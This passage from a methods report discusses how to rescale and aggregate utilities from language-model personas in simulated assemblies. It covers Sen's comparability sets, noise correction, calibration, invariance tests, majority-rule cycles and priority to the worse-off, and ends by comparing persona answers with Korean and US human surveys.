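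The sets rest on different assumptions about why factors vary. Using the joint set assumes that each variant is one complete proposal for comparing people, such as "count rating points equally". Using the range set assumes that each persona's unit is independently uncertain, so we can't learn anything about C's factor from B's. This second assumption is false in the example, because the variant that raises one factor lowers the other.

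Pivato distinguishes two ways to understand an incomplete comparison, which help in choosing between the sets. In the first, a true comparison exists but we don't know it. The variants are then imperfect measurements, and the truth could easily be a mixture, with ratings more accurate for B and dollars more accurate for C. This favours the range set, or something near it. In the second, there is no truth beyond the comparisons we can meaningfully make. A combination then belongs in the set only if it is a reasonable way of comparing people, and a mixture of rating points and dollars is not.

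For personas the second reading seems more natural, because it is hard to see what would make one set of units the true one for profiles in a prompt. But it still allows some mixtures. Real surveys often let people choose their language, so an assembly in which some personas answer in Spanish and others in English is an ordinary design, as is one in which researchers assign paraphrases to personas at random. Nobody would run an assembly that added some citizens' ratings to sums of money named by others. A sensible middle course is to mix factors freely among the wordings and languages of a single format, but never between formats.

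Another drawback of the range set is that it depends on how we carry out step 5. Suppose ten personas all have a factor of 1 in the reference format. Under willingness to pay, one very rich persona has a factor of 11 and the other nine stay at 1. The average is then 2, and dividing by it lowers the nine to 0.5. Each of the nine now has a range from 0.5 to 1, so the range set allows one of them to count twice as much as another, although their factors were equal under both variants. Dividing by the median would avoid this, because the median stays at 1. The joint set gives the same verdicts whether we divide by the average or the median.

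### Separating noise from real variation

Even if a persona's true factor is the same under every variant, its estimates will differ. With a standard error of 0.1 and 60 variants, the estimates for a persona whose true factor is always 1 will typically run from about 0.77 to 1.23. Adding variants widens this false range, while adding repeats narrows it.

This distorts the range set much more than the joint set. For example, suppose 100 personas all have a true factor of 1, and half of them gain 1.2 from x while the other half lose 1, so x is better by 10. The range set allows all the gainers to have a factor of 0.77 while all the losers have 1.23, which makes x worse by about 15. In the joint set, the personas' errors mostly cancel within each variant, so the total stays close to 10, with a standard error of about 1.

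To correct for noise, researchers first need to measure it. They can draw a random sample of each question's repeats, with replacement, fit the factors again, and do this many times. The standard deviation of the results is the standard error. If a persona's estimated factors have a variance of 0.0625 across variants (a standard deviation of 0.25) and the standard error is 0.15, the real variance is about

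0.0625 − 0.15² = 0.04,

which is a standard deviation of 0.2. Researchers can then pull each estimate towards the persona's average until the spread matches. Here that means multiplying each distance from the average by 0.2/0.25 = 0.8, so with an average of 1, an estimate of 1.5 becomes 1.4. The usual statistical correction would pull it further, to 1.32. That gives the best guess for each single factor but makes the collection of factors too narrow, and a set that is too narrow produces robust judgments that the real factors don't support.

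It is important to estimate the noise from actual repeats. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) had 200 personas answer two sets of questions, about PCs and mobile devices, on three occasions. It compared the variance between occasions with the variance implied by a Rasch model, a standard model that predicts each answer from the respondent's level and the question's difficulty. The actual variance was only 0.38 and 0.34 times the implied variance for the two sets. In the example above, a researcher who relied on such a model could overestimate the noise variance almost threefold, subtract about 0.06 instead of 0.0225, and conclude that the factor hardly varies.

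The number of repeats should depend on the language model. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė repeated their survey 20 times with the same 30 personas. The reliability of a single run ranged from 0.52 for DeepSeek 3.2 to 0.93 for several models, including GPT-5.4, where 1 means that repeats agree perfectly. By the standard formula for averaging repeated measurements, it would take about twelve DeepSeek 3.2 runs to match the reliability of one GPT-5.4 run.

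Noise is usually not the main source of variation. In the same study, average answers differed by 0.05 points between two repeats and by 0.26 points between the Lithuanian and English questionnaires. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) asked personality questions in several ways and found that people's results agreed closely across versions (coefficients between 0.88 and 0.94), while those of four language models generally agreed less. Neither study measured rescaling factors, however, and if switching languages raised every answer by 0.26 points, it would change only the constant, which cancels.

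A split of the fitted factors into parts shows which variation matters:

log sᵢᵥ = pᵢ + qᵥ + gᵢᵥ + error.

The term pᵢ is persona i's usual stretch compared with its reference utilities, qᵥ is the variant's effect on all personas, and gᵢᵥ is its extra effect on persona i. If all the g terms are zero, every variant gives the same ratios between personas, and the comparability set shrinks to a single combination. *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice* (Crainic, Yee and Koh) uses a related method to divide the variance in simulated survey answers between choices such as model, persona, framing and temperature, across 2,592 combinations. An assembly could do the same for the g terms to find out whether answer format or wording widens the set more.

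Noise in the reference utilities does a different kind of damage, because it flattens the fitted line. If a persona's reference utilities have a true variance of 100 across outcomes and noise adds 25, a true factor of 1 will come out as 100/125 = 0.8. For a persona with a true variance of 400 and the same noise, it will come out as 0.94. The first persona then seems to lose influence whenever we leave the reference variant, though nothing about it has changed. One solution is to split the reference repeats into two halves, r′ and r″, and calculate

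s = cov(uᵥ, r′) / cov(r″, r′),

where cov is the covariance across outcomes. The noise in one half has no connection with the noise in the other, so with enough outcomes it has almost no effect on the ratio.

### Personas with factors near zero

A factor near zero means that a persona gave almost the same answer for every outcome. If the factor is accurate, the persona has almost no influence under that variant, which is reasonable for a citizen who doesn't care. But the model may instead be giving a default answer. In pilot runs by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, several models tended to choose the middle of the scale until the prompt told them not to adjust their answers to look good.

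If a persona rates a fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact both at 50 and fails the comprehension questions described earlier, researchers should treat its answers under that variant as missing, not as indifference. If too few personas remain, researchers should reject the whole variant by the standard they set in advance. Otherwise, they can fill the gap with the persona's full range of factors from the other variants in the same format. If the persona passes the comprehension questions, its small factor should stay.

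An estimate can also be negative, but rescaling factors must be positive because a negative one would reverse the persona's preferences. If the estimate is within noise of zero, the answers give no information about the persona's unit. If it is clearly negative, the persona has reversed its ranking, which only the whole profile can represent.

The opposite problem arises when a persona's reference utilities barely differ. Suppose it rates three outcomes 50, 51 and 50 in the reference format, and 20, 60 and 20 under another variant. Its factor is 40, which far outweighs everyone else's in step 5. The factor is large only because the reference gap is tiny, and a small error in that gap could have a huge effect on the range set. The best protection is a reference variant in which every persona clearly distinguishes between the outcomes. If no such variant exists, it is safer to use whole profiles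 for everyone.

### Calibration questions and vignettes

The regression shows how a persona's unit changes between variants, but not whether two personas start with the same unit. Survey researchers face the same problem with people. According to *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025), one of the main reasons for scepticism about rating scales is that a "6 out of 10" may not mean the same thing for two people, or for one person a year apart.

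*Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem with *calibration questions*, which should have the same true answer for everyone. One asks people to rate how dark a circle is on a scale from 0 to 100. If one person's ratings of several circles are twice as far apart as another's, the difference is probably due to how they use the scale. Among roughly 3,350 online respondents, each person's answers were close to a linear transformation of everyone else's, apart from errors. The paper therefore describes a person's use of the scale with two numbers, a "shifter" and a "stretcher", which correspond to the constant and the factor in step 4.

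The stretcher was quite stable. Nearly 90% of its variance between people persisted over about seven weeks, compared with about half for the shifter. This is encouraging, since only the stretcher affects a sum of differences. But only about three-fifths of the variation in scale use was common to all topics, so a persona that rates circles like everyone else could still exaggerate on gun laws.

Personas are easier to calibrate than people in some ways. Benjamin and colleagues found that adjustments for single individuals are biased and noisy when there are few calibration questions, but a persona can answer hundreds. The same language model also reads every question, so differences between personas come from their profiles and not from eyesight. However, calibration questions correct only for how citizens use numbers. They can't show that two citizens who use the scale in the same way feel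 equally strongly, and they don't apply to forced choice or willingness to pay.

An older method, which Benjamin and colleagues trace to King and colleagues (2004), uses *anchoring vignettes*, short descriptions of imaginary people whose situations respondents rate as well as their own. Suppose a fuel price rise hurts one imaginary household slightly and another badly. Persona A rates their hardship at 30 and 50, and persona B rates it at 20 and 80. If both personas see the same real difference between the households, one point on A's scale equals three on B's. Now suppose A favors the carbon tax by 20 points and B opposes it by 45. The tax loses on the raw ratings, but it wins if we divide each persona's preference by the gap between its two vignette ratings, because 20/20 is more than 45/60.

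The economist Angus Deaton and others have objected that people may differ in their empathy for the person in the vignette, or fill in missing details from their own lives. This could be worse with personas, because a model playing a committed opponent of fuel taxes may describe the hardship as severe to suit the role. Dividing by the larger gap would then wrongly reduce the opponent's influence. Vignettes on subjects unrelated to the assembly's question would be safer.

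As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial of anchoring vignettes with language-model personas. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) comes closest. It uses semantic similarity to match a model's written answers to a set of typical statements, one for each point on a scale. All respondents are then scored against the same statements, but the scores measure how strongly an answer is worded, which for a persona may be mostly a matter of style.

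### Measurement invariance

Another tool tests whether a set of questions works in the same way for different groups. In the usual model, the answer to question j depends on a hidden attitude ξ:

Xⱼ = τⱼ + λⱼ·ξ + noise.

The intercept τⱼ is the answer at ξ = 0, and the loading λⱼ is how much the answer changes when the attitude changes by one unit. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) explains that *metric invariance* requires equal loadings in both groups but lets the intercepts differ. This condition looks very much like unit comparability.

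Metric invariance can't detect a stretch that affects all of a group's answers equally. If one group doubles all its answers, its loadings double, but a model with the original loadings and a hidden attitude that varies twice as much fits the answers equally well. Metric invariance can detect a change in some questions relative to others, so it is a group-level version of the test for a pure rescaling. If two groups pass, a single factor may be enough to describe the difference between them, but that factor need not be 1.

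Unlike vignettes, this tool has been tried on personas. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues, 2025) compared about 300 GPT-4o-mini personas with about 300 British respondents in each of four studies. It accepted metric invariance if requiring equal loadings in both groups lowered a standard measure of fit by no more than 0.010. Two new questionnaires about feelings towards AI passed, with drops of 0.008 and 0.006. One about computer skills narrowly failed, with a drop of 0.016, and one about noticing climate change failed clearly, with a drop of 0.041. The climate result is the most worrying for an assembly because climate change is the most political of the four topics.

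Cipriani and colleagues also compared male with female personas, which is closer to what an assembly needs. Metric invariance held in three studies and partly held in the climate study. But gender is an easy test, because a label that hardly affects the answers is unlikely to affect the loadings. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed only the gender in a profile, answers changed by an average of 0.06 standard deviations, compared with 0.49 when they changed whether the employee was a manager. The profiles also contained no party, and Cipriani and colleagues averaged three wordings of the prompt before the analysis, so the results don't show whether loadings change with wording.

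*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) scores forced choices with item response theory, a family of models that includes the Rasch model, to place respondents on a common scale. These models normally assume that each question works the same way for everyone, and an invariance test would check that assumption.

For a US assembly, the most useful test would compare Democratic with Republican personas separately under each variant. It would need several questions on each attitude and probably several hundred personas. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tried an invariance check with 100 personas per model and left it out of their scores because the fitting did not converge reliably on the shorter sets of questions.

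## Testing which aggregate judgments hold across the whole set

Once every persona has a rescaling factor under every variant, deciding a pair of outcomes takes only a few sums. As before, dᵢ is the amount by which persona i prefers x to y, and aᵢᵥ is that persona's factor under variant v. For the joint set, calculate

Dᵥ = a₁ᵥ·d₁ + a₂ᵥ·d₂ + … + aₙᵥ·dₙ

for each variant and look at the signs.

| Signs of D across the variants | Verdict |
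|---|---|
| None negative, at least one positive | x is better |
| None positive, at least one negative | y is better |
| All zero | x and y are equally good |
| Some positive, some negative | Undecided |

With the range set, each persona's factor can take any value between its own lowest and highest. No persona's factor restricts another's, so the worst case for x gives everyone who gains from x their lowest factor and everyone who loses their highest:

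worst D = (sum of lowest factor × gain, over gainers) − (sum of highest factor × loss, over losers).

If this sum is zero or more, x is robustly at least as good as y. Swapping x and y gives the test in the other direction. For a panel of 100 personas, these two sums replace a search through as many as 2¹⁰⁰ extreme points.

Researchers who mix factors within an answer format but not between formats can run the range test separately for each format, and the judgment has to pass in every format. If the spacing of a persona's utilities changes between variants, the joint test uses each variant's own utilities instead of the factors.

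### A worked case with three outcomes

Take three personas, A, B and C, three outcomes, and these illustrative utilities:

| Outcome | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| y | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| z | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The Pareto rule decides no pair because A, B and C don't all agree on any of them. A prefers x to y, but B prefers y. A prefers x to z, but C prefers z. A and B prefer y to z, but C prefers z.

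Suppose three variants give the factors below, scaled so that A's factor is always 1.

| Factors for A, B, C | Total for x | Total for y | Total for z | y minus x | y minus z | x minus z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| 1, 2, 2 | 2 | 7 | 6 | +5 | +1 | −4 |
| 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | +0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |

Under the joint set, y is better than both x and z, because all the signs in both columns are positive. The last column has mixed signs, so x and z are an undecided pair.

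The range set keeps A's factor at 1 and lets B's and C's vary separately between 0.5 and 2. Compared with x, y gives A 1 less and B 3 more. Its advantage is at least 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so y is still better than x across the whole set. Compared with z, y gives A 1 more, B 3 more and C 3 less. The total difference ranges from 1 + 0.5 × 3 − 2 × 3 = −3.5 to 1 + 2 × 3 − 0.5 × 3 = +5.5, so this pair is now undecided. The comparison of x with z is also undecided, since the difference ranges from −4 to +0.5.

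In the joint set, y stays above z because B's and C's factors rise and fall together. B's gain of 3 therefore always cancels C's loss of 3, and A's gain of 1 decides the ranking. The judgment fails in the range set because that set also combines B's factor from the third variant with C's from the second, a pairing that occurred in no variant. Trusting the judgment means assuming that whatever stretches B's answers stretches C's equally.

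Dividing by the average factor under each variant, instead of holding A's at 1, would change the ranges but none of these three verdicts.

### Why checking the variants is enough

Because D is a weighted sum of the factors, a judgment that holds under all three measured combinations also holds under every mixture of them. For example, an equal mixture of the second and third variants has factors of 1, 1.25 and 1.25. The difference between y and x is −1 + 1.25 × 3 = 2.75, which is halfway between 5 and 0.5.

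The joint test therefore takes little computation, even for a long list. With the 373 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* and 60 variants, a computer needs to store only 22,380 totals, one for each outcome under each variant, and can then compare any pair by subtraction. The range test can't reuse totals, because a persona who gains in one comparison may lose in the next and so need a different factor.

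### Sen's degree of comparability

Sen also proposed a measure of a set's degree of comparability. As usually stated, it divides the lowest ratio between two personas' factors anywhere in the set by the highest, then averages the results over all pairs of personas. Anyone publishing this figure should check the formula against Sen's 1970 book and the 1972 correction.

| Pair of personas | Joint set: ratio of factors | Lowest ÷ highest | Range set: ratio of factors | Lowest ÷ highest |
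|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 to 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.25 |
| A and C | 0.5 to 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.25 |
| B and C | Always 1 | 1 | 0.25 to 4 | 0.0625 |
| **Degree (average)** | | **0.5** | | **0.19** |

The degree is 1 under unit comparability, where every ratio is fixed, and 0 when nothing is comparable and the ratios run from near zero to infinity. Dividing by the average factor instead of holding A's factor at 1 would raise the range set's degree to 0.30 but leave the joint set's at 0.5, which is another reason to prefer the joint set for reporting the degree.

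The degree describes only the factors, so we can't use it to predict how many pairs a set will decide. A set with a degree of 0.5 may decide every pair on a list of lopsided choices and almost none on a list of close ones. Researchers can also restrict more than the factors. Fine (1996), in *Reconciling interpersonal comparability and the intensity of preference*, shows that adding utilities decides more as the range of permitted utilities narrows. He describes narrowing it by limiting either the trade-offs between people or how intense a preference between alternatives can be.

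### What to report

The share of pairs decided is the obvious main figure to report. In the example it is two of three for the joint set, one of three for the range set and none for the Pareto rule. The share should always appear next to the Pareto figure, since pairs on which all personas agree need no comparison between personas. The share is also easy to inflate. Suppose a list of ten outcomes has 45 pairs, of which the test decides 15, or 33%. Adding an asteroid impact that every persona ranks last adds ten decided pairs and raises the share to 45%, although no judgment about the original outcomes has changed.

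Knowing which outcomes are unbeaten is more useful for making a decision. Under the joint set, only y is unbeaten, and it is also at least as good as every other outcome. Under the range set, y and z are both unbeaten, but neither is robustly better than the other.

An unbeaten outcome may still be a poor choice. Suppose persona A gives outcomes p, q and r utilities of 10, 0 and 4, and persona B gives them 0, 10 and 4. One variant gives A a factor of 1 and B a factor of 0.1, and another reverses these factors. The totals are 10, 1 and 4.4 under the first variant, and 1, 10 and 4.4 under the second. Neither p nor q robustly beats r, yet r doesn't come first under either variant or any mixture of the two. A report should therefore mark the unbeaten outcomes that come first somewhere in the set. Some readers will still prefer r as a compromise, but they need a reason other than its total.

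For each robust judgment, readers also need to know how narrowly it holds. The raw difference in totals is a bad guide, because its size depends on how we scale the factors. In the example, y's smallest lead over z is 1 and its smallest lead over x is 0.5, which makes the judgment against z look safer. Dividing total gains by total losses under each variant avoids this problem:

| Judgment | Gains ÷ losses under the three variants | Smallest |
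|---|---|---|
| y better than x | 3, 6, 1.5 | 1.5 |
| y better than z | 1.33, 1.17, 1.67 | 1.17 |

The judgment against z is more fragile than the judgment against x. If C's factor under the second variant were a little more than 17% higher, with A's and B's unchanged, z would overtake y. The judgment against x would hold even if the loser's factor rose by up to 50% under the variant least favourable to that judgment. These smallest ratios play the same role as the breaking points in the discussion of Nero, except that they start from the measured factors rather than from the assumption that everyone's factor is equal.

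The record for an undecided pair should list the variants on each side, as the earlier record for the carbon tax does. For x and z, the first two variants would be on one side and the third on the other. For a range set, the record should instead give the combination of factors that makes the judgment fail and the variants that supplied each factor.

Sorting the outcomes in a ranking with gaps into tiers, and treating each tier as roughly level, doesn't work because incomparability is not generally transitive, as Piggins and Salles point out. Under the range set, y and z are undecided and so are z and x. Grouping undecided outcomes together would therefore put all three in one tier, even though y is robustly better than x. A diagram with an arrow for each robust judgment would show that judgment without suggesting that undecided outcomes are close.

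A long list of undecided pairs may disappoint whoever commissioned the assembly. Pivato argues that some incompleteness may be inevitable in a diverse society, because people's preferences, values and conceptions of justice often conflict. Sen's later article *The importance of incompleteness* treats it as an essential part of rational reflection. These arguments support accepting some undecided pairs, but not every undecided pair is informative. If a pair is undecided because of a bad translation, for example, the result shows only that the translation needs fixing.

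### Accepting what most variants support

Under Sen's rule, a pair stays undecided if even one of 60 variants gives a different verdict from the rest. A reasonable argument for accepting the majority verdict instead is that, for any pair, it contradicts the fewest variants. Choosing the majority verdict for every pair therefore minimizes the total number of contradictions with the variants. *Is the preference of the majority representative?* (Bhattacharya and Gravel, 2021) studies majority preferences from a similar angle, using distance between preferences.

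The trouble is that the closest collection of verdicts may not be a ranking. Take three new personas, whose illustrative utilities for p, q and r are (2, 1, 0) for A, (0, 2, 1) for B and (1, 0, 2) for C. With equal factors, every outcome has a total of 3. Now suppose each of three variants doubles one persona's factor:

| Factors for A, B, C | Total for p | Total for q | Total for r | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
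| 2, 1, 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | p, q, r |
| 1, 2, 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | q, r, p |
| 1, 1, 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | r, p, q |

Two of the three variants rank p above q, two rank q above r, and two rank r above p, so for every outcome, a majority of variants rank another above it. The majority verdicts on the three pairs contradict the variants three times in total. The ranking p, q, r contradicts them four times, but only the ranking can be used to choose an outcome. Sen's rule leaves all three pairs undecided.

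Raising the threshold makes cycles rarer but does not eliminate them. Each variant ranks the outcomes consistently, so its ranking contradicts at least one step of any cycle. In a cycle of m steps, the shares of variants that contradict each step therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of those shares is 1/m or more. With a threshold of 95%, at most 5% of variants can contradict any given step, so a cycle needs at least 20 steps and therefore at least 20 outcomes.

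Twenty outcomes are also enough to produce a cycle at the 95% threshold. The example extends to 20 personas, each of whose rankings starts one outcome later than the previous persona's and wraps round at the end. Each persona's utilities run from 19 for its top outcome down to 0. Each of 20 variants doubles a different persona's factor. With equal factors, all the outcomes would have the same total, so each variant's ranking matches that of the persona whose factor it doubles. The first outcome therefore beats the second under 19 of the 20 variants (95%), the second beats the third under 19, and so on until the last beats the first under 19.

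The threshold can also fail in a milder way with only three outcomes. Suppose 18 of 20 variants rank them x, y, z, one ranks them y, z, x, and one ranks them z, x, y. Then x beats y under 19 variants and y beats z under 19, but x beats z under only 18. If the first two judgments meet the threshold and the third, which follows from them, does not, the accepted judgments no longer form a partial ranking.

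To rule out cycles among K outcomes, the share of variants that must agree on each comparison has to be greater than (K − 1)/K. For 373 outcomes, this is more than 99.7%. With 60 variants, support falls to 98.3% if just one variant disagrees, so only unanimity guarantees there are no cycles. The same is true whenever there are at least as many outcomes as variants.

*The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) finds a related problem where the votes belong to people and the alternatives differ in who exists. A cycle can arise even under its "almost weak Pareto principle". The paper also shows that if a ranking has no cycles, treats people impartially and makes no comparisons between them, every individual has a kind of veto, because either adding that person or leaving them out can block an alternative that makes everyone else better off. In both settings, avoiding cycles gives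 a single dissenting vote great power, which is harder to justify when the vote comes from a badly worded prompt than when it comes from a person.

Piggins and Salles discuss two theories of vagueness. On supervaluation theory, a vague statement is true only if it is true under every acceptable way of making it precise, which matches Sen's rule. Fuzzy set theory gives statements degrees of truth, and the share of variants that support a judgment looks like such a degree. Together, the theories suggest that an assembly can publish this share next to every pair, so that readers can tell a 59-to-1 split from a 30-to-30 split, while counting only unanimous judgments as decided. Near-copies of a prompt will distort the share, as they would an average.

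Dropping a few variants from the whole ensemble is another way to relax the rule. If the same variants are dropped for every pair, unanimity among the rest still gives a partial ranking. The 95% rule may not, because it can ignore one variant when comparing x with y and a different one when comparing y with z.

### Agreement in a sample of variants

If 30 randomly chosen variants all agree, up to about 10% of the full list could still disagree, at the 95% confidence level, by the calculation used earlier for sampled variants.

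That limit applies to one judgment chosen in advance. A list of 20 outcomes has 190 pairs, which gives 380 possible judgments, counting both directions. Some of the weak ones will survive by luck. If we want 95% confidence that every surviving judgment is within the limit, we can allow each of the 380 only a 0.05/380 chance of surviving when it is outside the limit. With 30 variants, the limit then rises to about 26%. Lowering it to 10% again takes 85 variants.

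Sampling within each combination of format and template, as suggested earlier, leaves few draws per combination. If five variants agree, up to 45% of that combination's wordings could still disagree. Five wordings per template are therefore too few to support the claim that a judgment "holds for willingness to pay".

### Uncertainty from the panel of personas

A panel of personas is usually a sample too, but the uncertainty from sampling personas needs separate treatment. Suppose 100 personas come from census profiles. Under the variant least favourable to x, they prefer x by 0.3 on average after rescaling, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The judgment is robust for these 100 personas, but with a standard error of 1.5/√100 = 0.15, another 100 might give a different result.

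Ordinary statistics handle sampling error better than a unanimity test does, because sampling error has a known distribution. We therefore shouldn't add other possible panels to the comparability set. If we redraw the panel at random from the same personas, the average will be negative about 2% of the time, so a thousand redraws would almost certainly include a reversal. If we required unanimity, fewer judgments would remain as we ran more redraws, even though we had learned nothing new about the scales.

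A simple test works variant by variant:

1. Calculate the average rescaled difference between x and y, and its standard error, under each variant.
2. Subtract 1.645 standard errors from each average.
3. Accept x as better for the wider population of personas if every result is above zero.

In the example, 0.3 − 1.645 × 0.15 is about 0.05, so the least favourable variant passes. With 50 personas and the same spread, it would fail. The test needs no correction for the number of variants. If the judgment is false, x is not better in the wider population under at least one variant. That variant has at most about a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that all the variants pass is also at most about 5%.

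Treating personas as independent is safer here than in the sign test that produced so many false positives for Helm and Priebe, because a wording that affects every persona is part of the variant. Sen's rule compares one variant with another.

A report can then put each pair into one of three groups: undecided across the variants, decided for this panel only, or decided for the wider population of personas. Generating more profiles is inexpensive and can move pairs from the second group to the third, but a larger panel won't resolve a genuine difference between variants. With six personas per question, many close judgments in the 2025 assembly would have fallen into the second group. If the panel is meant to represent only its own members, as when each persona stands for one participant in a real assembly, there is no wider population, so the second and third groups merge.

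### Giving priority to the worse-off

Many people think gains matter more for those who are badly off, and this view changes what an assembly has to measure. Its strictest version, *leximin*, compares the worst-off person under one outcome with the worst-off person under the other. If they are equally well off, it compares the next worst-off, and so on.

Applied to the first worked case, with all factors at 1, leximin gives the same order as the sum. But under unit comparability we can add any constant to one persona's utilities, so suppose we add 5 to all of B's:

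| Outcome | Original utilities, worst-off first | With 5 added to B's, worst-off first |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 2, 5 |
| y | 0, 1, 3 | 0, 1, 8 |
| z | 0, 0, 3 | 0, 3, 5 |
| **Leximin ranking** | **y, z, x** | **z, x, y** |

The addition leaves every difference between totals unchanged, but it moves y from first place to last under leximin, so leximin needs comparable levels of utility. The regression constants measure how far a persona's answers shift between variants. They don't show whether B is better off than C to begin with, so they don't supply those levels.

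Caradonna and Raines derive the sum partly from an axiom that shifting any one person's utilities by a constant must leave the social ranking unchanged. Someone who favours the worse-off has to reject that axiom. Levels may also be hard to measure, because people's shifters were much less stable over time than their stretchers in the calibration study described earlier. Crude comparisons of levels, like those Pivato describes, may settle extreme cases, but two personas who both have jobs and homes are harder to rank.

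Moderate priority needs even more information than leximin. Blackorby and Bossert review a theorem for societies of three or more people whose levels and differences are both comparable. If a complete ranking treats people impartially, obeys the strong Pareto rule, avoids an extreme preference for inequality and ignores people whom a choice doesn't affect, it must either follow the sum whenever totals differ or be leximin. A compromise that meets those other conditions needs utilities with a fixed unit or a meaningful zero. The Kolm-Pollak rules, for example, rank outcomes by

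−(e^(−γ·u₁) + e^(−γ·u₂) + … + e^(−γ·uₙ)),

where a larger γ gives more priority to the worse-off. With γ close to 0 the ranking approaches the sum, and as γ grows it approaches a rule that looks only at the worst-off person. But doubling everyone's utilities has the same effect as doubling γ. A stretch that all personas share, which is harmless in a sum, can therefore change the ranking.

If researchers know from the profiles who is worse off, they can give those personas a fixed extra weight and keep using Sen's rule. Suppose C is poor and counts double in the original example. The differences between z and y become +2, +5 and +0.5 under the three variants, so z is now robustly better than y, reversing the earlier result. The test also ranks z above x. If people disagree about whether C should count once or twice, both weights belong in the set, and only the judgment that y is better than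 x holds across it. Fine connects such weights to intensity, showing that greater weight for the worse-off corresponds to greater aversion to satisfying people's higher levels of preference.

Using fixed weights assumes that the same people are worse off under every outcome. In the example, if the original utilities are comparable in level, C is at 0 under x and y but at 3 under z, where A and B are at 0. Doubling C's weight gives priority to all of C's gain, including the part that makes C the best-off person in the group.

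## Checking the results against human respondents

A robust judgment holds under every variant, but a single language model may have written all the answers. If the model misrepresents the public in the same way whatever the wording, its answers will be consistent but wrong. This kind of error can be detected only by comparing the results with answers from real people.

### Errors that every variant shares

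Suppose the model makes every persona a little too fond of x. Each measured difference is then dᵢ + c, where dᵢ is the true difference for the citizen behind the profile and c is the shared lean. Under variant v, the total becomes

a₁ᵥ·(d₁ + c) + … + aₙᵥ·(dₙ + c) = Dᵥ + n·c,

because the fitting procedure sets the average factor to 1 under every variant. The lean therefore moves every total by the same amount. With 100 personas and c = 0.3, true totals of −20, −12 and −5 under three variants become +10, +18 and +25. For the citizens y is robustly better, but the assembly reports that x is. More wordings won't expose the mistake, and more personas will only make the wrong result look more precise.

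A shared error in the units is just as hard to detect. Suppose the model triples the strength of rural Republicans' preferences about guns under every wording. The regression compares each persona only with its own reference utilities, so it gives these personas a factor of 1 under every wording. The comparability set therefore never includes the factor of 1/3 that would correct the exaggeration.

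In the extreme case, a model might give exactly the same utilities however researchers asked. The set would then contain a single combination of factors, and Sen's degree of comparability would be 1, as if we knew exactly how the citizens' units compare, even though we would have learned only that the model is consistent.

### Wobble and reasonable disagreement

Sen's set is meant to contain the reasonable views about how one person's gains compare with another's. The spread between prompts measures how much a model's answers change with the prompt. Switching to a model whose answers change less will shrink the measured set, and switching to one whose answers change more will widen it, even though nobody has learned anything about how Ann's gains compare with Bob's.

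There is more reason to include answer formats in the set than paraphrases, because a format can express a view about fair comparison that someone could defend, such as "count every rating point equally" or "count every dollar equally". Nobody believes that people's gains compare in the way the seventh paraphrase implies. If two paraphrases give different results for a pair, the measurement is unreliable, but a difference between ratings and dollars may reflect a real dispute about whose gains should count for more. An assembly's report should therefore separate the pairs that are undecided because of wording from those that are undecided because of format.

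### Korean personas and Korean surveys

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* compared personas with the public. It put eight policy questions from two national surveys to 640 Korean personas, with equal numbers for each combination of sex, age group, education and region. Each question offered two positions. The main model was GPT-6-sol, and five other models answered the same questions.

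The share of GPT-6-sol personas choosing a position differed from the share of real respondents choosing it by an average of 29 percentage points across demographic groups. The average gap was large in every group, ranging from 21 to 40 points.

The personas did no better on differences between groups. In 110 comparisons where the survey showed one group favouring a position more than another, the personas matched the direction in 49, reversed it in 51 and tied in 10. Small differences in the survey may be noise, but the personas also did badly in the 39 comparisons where the real groups differed by more than 5 points, matching the direction in 14 and reversing it in 19. None of the other models matched the direction in more than 51 of the 110.

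The personas also resembled one another too closely. On three of the original survey questions, respondents pick a first and second choice from eight or nine options. Two GPT-6-sol personas of the same sex, age group, education and region gave the same pair of answers 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two real people.

A persona with four demographic facts reduced the average gap per question from 41 points to 30, but a full life story brought no further improvement, at 31. Format made little difference to this average. The gap was 32 points with a neutral option and 29 with labelled positions, but rose to 36 when each position was rated separately.

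A stable average gap can hide large changes on individual questions. The table gives the percentage choosing the first position. The last column comes from the original survey questions, with the options in random order.

| First position against second | People | Six models, two-way choice | GPT-6-sol, two-way choice | GPT-6-sol, original question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment or growth | 68 | 69–100 | 90 | 97 |
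| Environmental penalties or voluntary efforts | 54 | 1–43 | 43 | 76 |
| Climate adaptation or energy transition | 70 | 81–100 | 97 | 42 |
| Renewables or recycling technology | 51 | 12–71 | 12 | 95 |
| Flexible work or higher leave pay | 61 | 80–100 | 100 | 92 |
| Childcare or better curriculum | 58 | 43–92 | 79 | 88 |
| Tax benefits or cash for families | 56 | 2–11 | 11 | 9 |
| Easier home loans or reserved housing | 53 | 16–100 | 98 | Too few answers |

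These figures allow a rough test of the unanimity rule, counting respondents on each side instead of adding utilities. If all six models must agree on the majority position, the rule decides five questions. The human majority agrees with the models on three of these and disagrees on two, penalties and tax benefits.

If the original questions must agree as well, only three questions remain decided. The extra format removes the mistake about penalties, but it also removes the correct result on climate adaptation. The mistake about tax benefits remains, since only 2% to 11% of personas prefer them to cash, depending on the model and the format, compared with 56% of people. Eight questions are too few to estimate an error rate, but the mistake about tax benefits is the kind of failure that the objection predicts.

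The mismatch appears in the US as well as Korea. On five Pew Research Center questions, answers from 256 US personas run on GPT-6-sol differed from the survey results by an average of 33 points. On abortion, 97% of the personas took the position that 61% of real respondents took.

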